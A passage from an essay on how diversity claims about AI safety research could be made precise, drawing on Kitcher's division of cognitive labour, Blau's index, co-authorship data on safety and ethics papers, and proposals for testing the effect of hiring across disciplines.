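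The same gap affects arguments about policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that Ahmed and colleagues noted the outsized influence of a relatively small group on policy. Concern about this influence is a concern about disparity, and doubling the number of disciplines in the field would not address it if the same few people kept advising ministers.

The inference would be sound if the proposal transferred some control, for example if a laboratory gave the economist a budget and an equal vote on which projects to fund. That would reduce disparity directly, and would do so just as much if the new voter were a ninth person with the same training and opinions as everyone else.

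### Varied fields made of uniform teams

So far the newcomers have all joined a single team. But many arguments for diversity concern a whole field, and the best known of them doesn't require any team to be diverse.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a field can benefit when its scientists pursue different approaches. Suppose scientists know of two approaches to a problem and all agree on which is more promising. If each sensibly chooses that one, nobody tries the other, even though the field would be more likely to solve the problem if a few people did.

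Suppose a field has ten teams. If all ten take approach A, they have a 50% chance of success. If only seven take A, the chance is still 45%, because the last three add little. Three teams on approach B would have a 20% chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, this split gives the field a 56% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.55 × 0.80), compared with 50% if all ten teams take A.

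Kitcher also argued that ambition could produce this division without anybody planning it. Suppose the teams on a successful approach share the credit equally. When all ten work on A, each can expect 5% of the credit for a solution (50% divided by ten). After the split, each team on A can expect 6.4% and each team on B 6.7%. A team that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to try the less popular approach.

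This is an argument for variety in approaches across a field. It doesn't require separation, because everyone can agree that one approach is better, or variety within teams, since each team works on one approach. Kitcher's incentive depends on competition for prestige, which can leave a few winners with most of it, so some disparity may help produce the variety.

The incentive works only if a team can afford to follow it. If a few funders who all prefer A pay for every team, no team can try B, however much credit B might earn. It is therefore important to have variety among funders, or at least a rule that they reserve some money for unpopular approaches. This matters for AI safety, where researchers surveyed by AE Studio doubted that existing work covered the plausible approaches well.

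*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) adds a reason to keep several approaches alive. Early success can commit a uniform group to an approach that later turns out to be inferior. Diverse groups of people can avoid this, but the paper lists drawbacks, including extra coordination, difficulty in communicating and personal tension. It proposes building communities of diverse AI models, which could avoid most of these drawbacks. A field of uniform teams, each favouring a different approach, might also avoid some of them, because people who favour different approaches wouldn't have to work together.

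Kitcher's argument applies to rival approaches that teams can pursue separately, but not to Irving and Askell's experiments, where someone who understands the AI proposal and someone who understands human judges must work on the same design. A psychologist working on a separate project would not have fixed the game with the photograph. Whether variety belongs within a team or across teams therefore depends on whether the work divides into independent attempts or parts of a single attempt.

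A field can increase the variety within its teams without hiring anyone new. Suppose 64 researchers, half in machine learning and half in social science, form eight uniform teams of eight. Blau's index is 0.50 for the field and 0 within each team. If each team then exchanges just one member with a team from the other discipline, the field's index stays the same, but the index within each team rises to 0.22, or 44% of the value for an even mix.

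Published work on AI safety and ethics looks closer to the uniform arrangement. Of the 6,442 papers that Roytburg and Miller analysed, 2,874 matched only their safety keywords, 2,959 matched only their ethics keywords and 609 (9.5%) matched both. The literature is almost evenly divided between the two fields, but about nine papers in ten matched only one set of keywords. Safety and ethics authors are also somewhat isolated from each other. Five or fewer steps of co-authorship link 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random. Since the keywords describe papers and not people's training, a paper that matched only one set could still have authors from several disciplines.

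Gómez-Zará, Das and colleagues (2022) calculate that 18 students can form six teams of three in 190,590,400 ways. Their paper, *In search of diverse and connected teams*, presents an algorithm that looks for arrangements in which teams are diverse and their members already know one another. The algorithm tries to increase both variety and disparity, as Harrison and Klein define them. Anyone using such an algorithm to form research teams should first decide whether they want more disparity.

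### What a precise claim specifies

"AI safety should be more diverse" could support any of the three hires, a code of conduct, a change in who controls the money, or no change to any team. A claim that someone could test has to be much narrower. It should specify:

- the attribute, and whether differences in it count as separation, variety or disparity
- the group, such as one team, all the teams in a laboratory or the whole field
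- the change, including what resources and authority any newcomers receive
- the expected benefit, how the change would produce it, and what the alternative is.

Irving and Askell's argument can meet this standard. One precise version would be that a team testing debate will find more flaws in its experiments before running them if it next hires an experimental psychologist, with a budget for participants and a say in the design, instead of another machine learning researcher. The attribute is discipline, the type is variety and the group is one team. To test this, a laboratory with several such teams could randomly choose which ones get a psychologist, then ask outside experts who don't know which teams had one to count the flaws that remain in each design.

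A claim about dissent would need a different test. The laboratory could ask a sceptic to write objections to some proposals, chosen at random, before the team decides on them. It would then have to check whether the objections led the team to drop more of the projects that would have failed, which is difficult because nobody learns how an abandoned project would have turned out. To avoid this problem, the laboratory could use proposals for experiments that another group had already run but not yet published.
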